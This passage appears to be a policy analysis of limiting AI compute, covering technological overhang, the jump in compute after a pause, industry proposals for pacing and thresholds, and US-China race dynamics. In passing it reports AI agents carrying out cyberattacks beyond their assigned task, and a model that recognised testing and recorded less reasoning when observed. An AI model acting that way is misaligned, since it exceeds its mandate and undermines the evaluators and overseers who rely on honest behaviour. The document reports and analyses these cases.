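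AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event interrupted a steady trend and rapid growth then returned progress to that trend. The closest match was the land speed record. World War II stopped progress in 1939, and although someone set a new record in 1947, significant progress resumed only in 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once private buyers could get them, somebody put one in a car. The record then rose extremely fast for two years before stalling again just short of the old trend.

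Other candidate examples of overhang fit less well. Growth in optical cable capacity paused and then caught up, but only because the next design required three simultaneous improvements. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that brewers had saved up years of cost reductions. The US navy between the world wars came up as a partial case in a LessWrong discussion of *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, but the other great powers' navies showed no such pattern.

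AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Restrictions are seldom lifted completely. For example, biologists paused all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the pause a year later with strict guidelines. Investors and talented people leave a restricted field and may not come back quickly. A ban also reduces demand for the field's inputs, so they improve more slowly. Even advocates of nuclear power don't expect a full rebound. They hope lighter regulation would make plants about ten times cheaper, while the 1960s trend, had it continued, would have made them about a million times cheaper by now.

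The search makes overhang look unlikely as a general rule, but it can't yield a probability without a count of how many graphs contain an outside interruption. One reader told AI Impacts that AI may differ from most technologies because their progress depends on research into the technology itself, whereas AI progress may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

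This objection is stronger against some limits than others. Jet engines kept improving after 1939 because the demand came from aircraft, not racing cars. Similarly, if a cap applied to training but not inference, companies serving customers would keep paying for better chips. A limit on chip production would remove most of that effect.

Suppose a restriction on training lasts five years, while methods become 1.9 times as efficient each year. The table shows how much more effective compute the first training run after the restriction could use than the largest run before it, if both used the same share of the world's chips.

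| What happens to the stock of chips | Change in chips | Gain in methods | Total jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 98-fold | 25-fold | 2,400-fold |
| Grows 1.5-fold a year because demand falls | 7.6-fold | 25-fold | 190-fold |
| Stays the same | None | 25-fold | 25-fold |
| Falls by nine tenths | A tenth remains | 25-fold | 2.5-fold |

The last two rows probably overstate the jump, since researchers with fewer chips for experiments would find fewer new methods. Idle chip factories are also a form of overhang, but they would take time to restart and would then add chips gradually. Without restrictions, the same growth in chips and a threefold yearly gain in methods would have produced a 24,000-fold increase over the five years. Even the worst case in the table therefore stays below the unrestricted trend, though most of its progress comes at once.

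The AI Futures Project calls compute that an agreement keeps out of AI development "dry tinder" because it could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. Plan A therefore includes a way for each side to destroy the other's chips. The group also warns that companies could generate data for later use even during a complete pause on frontier training.

A government could reduce the jump by lifting the restriction in stages. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote the 2020 estimate of the brain's computing power and now works at Anthropic, is sceptical of plans for one long pause followed by renewed racing. He prefers standards that developers must meet again at each new level of capability. A staged approach would work if the restriction ended as planned, but not if a treaty collapsed in a crisis, because the restriction would then end all at once.

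### If institutions set the pace

Many people who oppose hardware limits think the danger is overstated or that something else will contain it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and on open-ended tasks. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

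On this view, a limit on chips restricts the wrong thing. A hospital that takes five years to change its procedures won't be overwhelmed by a model that improves every six months. Narayanan adds that many proposed defences against superintelligence would make society less resilient by concentrating corporate and government power. Hardware limits are open to this criticism, since a few governments would decide who may train what.

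The argument is convincing for most of the economy, but not for AI research, because a company that uses AI to develop AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals, courts or customers to change. Kapoor and his co-authors take automated AI research seriously, though they don't assume it leads to superintelligence. An attacker doesn't need society's cooperation either. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned afterwards that within 6 to 12 months, more capable misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

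Resilience would help against such attacks with or without a limit, and a limit would give people more time to build resilience. The two policies conflict mainly if enforcing the limit concentrates power as much as Narayanan fears.

### Waiting for power and money to run out

Compute growth might slow enough by itself. Diário de Notícias' *CEO da OpenAI junta-se ao apelo de Amodei* reports that saturated power grids are delaying large American data centres and that developers are running out of human-written text for training. The newspaper suggests that a coordinated slowdown would conveniently give the companies more time.

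Money could become scarce too. In April 2026, Mint's *OpenAI Misses Key Revenue, User Targets in High-Stakes Sprint Toward IPO* reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told colleagues she worried about paying for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough. The company had committed to about $600 billion of future spending. It had just raised $122 billion but expected to spend it within three years, even if it met ambitious revenue targets.

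So far these pressures have slowed growth without stopping it. At 2.5-fold a year, the computing power of newly sold AI chips multiplies about tenfold in two and a half years. Economic limits also tend to loosen when they are most needed, because a company whose models can replace its own researchers will find it easier to raise money for more chips than one with a disappointing chatbot. If growth is about to stall anyway, a legal ceiling on chip production would do little economic harm, because it would block few chips that anyone was going to buy.

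### Testing, waiting periods and moving compute

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both called for limits on AI development, but neither asked for fewer chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a slower pace. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely.

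Amodei proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. He would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. A qualified agency would block models that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't specify what the thresholds should be. Anthropic has postponed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks and is testing a 14-day waiting period.

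In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All of these figures are medians of wide distributions. For comparison, Larsen and Dean estimate that capping research at 15 per cent of compute would gain a year.

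Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI favours thresholds based on a different measure, perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. According to the article, the company wants evolving limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, with safeguards required before developers cross each threshold. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss in the scaling laws, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of e², or about 7.4. The model is then as uncertain as if it had to choose among 7.4 equally likely tokens.

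Unlike a cap on training FLOP, a perplexity threshold still applies if a new method lets developers reach the same perplexity with a tenth of the compute. But perplexity misses much of what models gain from reinforcement learning and from thinking longer. It also depends on which text the model has to predict, and inspectors can't estimate it by counting chips. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity but did not specify the first threshold, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

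Rules based on capability or risk also need reliable tests. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but the company released it. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn in Common Dreams (2026) that under case-by-case approval, companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Counting chips or operations is a cruder way to measure danger, but a model can't lower the count by behaving well during an inspection.

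The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, would set thresholds first and act only if AI research crossed one. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that companies then get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They aren't certain that slowing down is worth it, so they want policies that would do little harm if the danger proved unreal and wouldn't penalise cautious developers. They fear that without preparation, a public backlash will lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres. Sanders's moratorium does poorly by their criteria because it would slow the use of existing AI as well as risky research.

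The AI Futures Project proposes a more forceful version. Frontier companies would have to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. They would also have to publish their safety results and most of the code, so a company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would give its discoveries to competitors. Auditors would check how the companies used their chips. This is a mild hardware limit because it restricts the use of chips but not their number.

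A fixed percentage limit on research compute loses its effect if the number of chips keeps growing. A company that cut research from 64 per cent of its compute, as in Larsen and Dean's example, to 5 per cent would have a thirteenth as much research compute. If its fleet then grew fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, its research compute would return to the original amount in about 22 months. A lasting slowdown would therefore require lowering the percentage over time or limiting the number of chips.

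The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act consider all of this too weak. Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, and said the driver should brake instead of easing off the accelerator. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked much of the proposal but, according to Common Dreams, doubted that Anthropic would lobby for it. The only bill its lobbyists had promoted would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

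Defenders of a shorter slowdown can cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2026 that if safe superintelligence would greatly extend people's lives, those now alive should accept a delay of only a few years at most. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. Carlsmith replies that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. Using that death rate and assuming a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, he finds that a year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. By this standard, Amodei's measures look too short, and a limit should end once safety research stops making useful progress.

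### Handing the lead to China

President Trump has said that the United States is ahead of China, that he wants to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Beijing dismissed the American companies' calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. If neither government will stop, restraint by one seems only to help the other.

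The effect of an American slowdown depends on why China is close behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China lags by six to seven months, and that the lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work. A slowdown would give them less to follow. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely.

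This leaves room for a moderate American slowdown but not a strict one. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a company that halves the size of its next training run falls behind by about three months, plus whatever it loses by running fewer experiments. Going from the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP of Nesov's 2026 estimate to MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would set American companies back more than two and a half years. No estimate of the American lead is that long, so MIRI's cap needs China's participation.

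China might have good reason to participate. Carlsmith argues that a race to superintelligence can resemble a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if one's own country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if the rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. Suppose a country values a future it leads at 100, a shared future at 75, a future its rival leads at 50, and extinction at zero:

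| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Own country goes slowly | 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 |
| Own country rushes | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 20 to 50, depending on who wins |

With these values, rushing is the better choice only if the rival rushes too. But if the country's leaders think the risk of extinction is 1 per cent whatever anyone does, rushing alone is worth 99 and going slowly together only about 74, so they would rush even if they were sure the rival would stop. Much of the disagreement about China therefore comes from different views of how dangerous AI is.

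Lifland would pause American research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate. He would resume only if China were determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead. He thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years, far longer than any American lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would like Amodei to state whether he would support a pause that included every country, but suspects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei would still say no. Amodei does want tighter limits on the chips that China can buy or rent, so even he considers hardware limits an effective way to hold back AI, at least in another country.
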